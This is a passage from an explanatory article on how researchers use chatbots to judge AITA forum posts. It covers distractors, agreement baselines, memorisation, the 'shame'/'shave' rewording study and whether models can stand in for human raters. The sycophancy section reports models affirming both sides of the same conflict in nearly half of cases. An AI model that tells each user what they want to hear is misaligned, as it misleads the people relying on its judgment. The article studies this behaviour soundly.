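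Irrelevant emotional content can also affect a model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell to models' instructions for judging 250 AITA posts. The probabilities of some verdicts moved by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but in no consistent direction across models. As May pointed out, irrelevant disgust has only minor effects on people's moral judgments. Three of the four models were very small, so the largest effects may not occur in leading chatbots.

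Researchers also use AITA to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. Some take posts where commenters blamed the poster and count how often a model says the poster did nothing wrong. This method treats the commenters' verdict as the correct answer. If 80 percent of commenters blamed the poster and a model doesn't, its answer might be sycophantic, but it might also match the view of the other 20 percent or of readers who didn't comment.

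Another test, which depends less on the forum being right, is to give a model opposing accounts of the same conflict. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this with AITA conflicts, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. A chatbot that tells Nina that Tom was wrong, and Tom that Nina was, is probably siding with whoever is asking. Telling both that they did nothing wrong is weaker evidence of this, because sometimes nobody is at fault.

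However, models blamed the narrator slightly more often when Sachdeva and van Nuenen added a self-defence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to posts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because it made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with such a line, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

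### What agreement with the forum shows

Simple agreement rates can make a model look better than it is. About 70 percent of AITA verdicts clear the poster, so a program that always answered NTA would agree with about 70 percent of them. A model that cleared 85 percent of posters at random would agree 64 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3). Researchers should report how much a model improves on these baselines and how well it identifies the posters whom commenters blame.

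A model may also be recalling a thread's verdict instead of predicting it, if the thread was in its training data. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used posts from early 2025 to reduce this risk, but newer models' training data may include those posts and their comments.

If a model predicts verdicts on new posts well, it has learned something about what AITA commenters write. It may have learned this from the many other sites where people discuss broken promises, rather than from AITA. Its accuracy also doesn't show that the commenters felt angry or that the people they blamed acted wrongly.

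A chatbot can learn a forum's opinion and still give a different verdict. It might clear Nina when she asks for its view but correctly predict that most AITA commenters would blame her. A researcher should ask for both the verdict and the prediction. If the prediction is accurate but the verdict differs, the chatbot has probably learned the forum's opinion, and later training may have led it to answer differently.

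### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Some psychologists have considered using language models in place of study participants. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios resembled text the model had been trained on. They changed a few words in 30 of the scenarios, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning was very different.

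In one original scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". The new version changes "shame" to "shave". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. People also approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners, while the model rated both highly.

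The researchers collected ratings from 374 Americans, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded scenarios.

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

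People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points, more than any of the models did. CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama here.

The high correlations for the original wording are less impressive than they look. People rated 16 of the 30 acts clearly good and 14 clearly bad. Scoring every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would give a correlation of 0.99 with the published averages, as high as any of the models achieved. The original test therefore shows that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, but it shows almost nothing about whether they could tell which of two bad acts people considered worse. Researchers studying moral reactions would often want to know that.

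Part of the drop after rewording is also statistical, since people's average ratings of the new scenarios were closer together, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve. But that can't explain why GPT-4o-mini strongly condemned a shave. All four models are now old, and current ones may well notice such changes. Anyone who wants to use a current model should test it on newly written cases that include mild and ambiguous acts.

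More recent chatbots can give typical answers and still be a poor substitute for a group of people. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study of 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The chatbots' answers were generally similar to people's but varied less, and they tended to be closer to those of older, white, male and college-educated respondents. AITA's commenters appear to be mostly young women, so the chatbots didn't resemble the people who write most of the forum's verdicts, at least on these quasi-legal questions.

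The lack of variation in a model's verdicts matters when people disagree. In the study of 2,939 posts, GPT-4.1, run at a setting that limits randomness, gave the same verdict all three times for 96 percent of posts. Running such a model 100 times on Tom's thread would mostly repeat one opinion and wouldn't show how the commenters split. A model might estimate that split if asked directly, but the researcher would still have to compare the estimate with real verdicts.

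### From model to text and from text to people

Using a chatbot's verdict as evidence of what people feel requires two separate inferences. The first is from the model to the text. To support it, a researcher has to test whether the model can predict how verdicts divide on threads that weren't in its training data. The second is from the text to people, and it needs evidence like the earlier comparison of AITA with panels of readers and the public. Evidence for one inference doesn't support the other, since a model could predict AITA verdicts perfectly while reproducing all of the forum's distortions.

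Errors in the two steps can also cancel out. Suppose again that 30 percent of readers condemn Nina but 56 percent of comments do, and that a chatbot made more lenient by later training condemns her in 32 percent of its answers. The comments exaggerated condemnation by 26 points, and later training reduced it by 24. Someone who compared the chatbot only with a survey of readers could wrongly conclude that it had learned public opinion from the forum. On a story about infidelity, where raters might be as harsh as the forum, the chatbot could be as far from readers' opinions as the comments are.

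A researcher who only wants to predict survey answers can skip both inferences and compare the chatbot's answers directly with people's. A good match would make the chatbot useful for similar questions, but it wouldn't show that forum text caused the match. The researcher would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.
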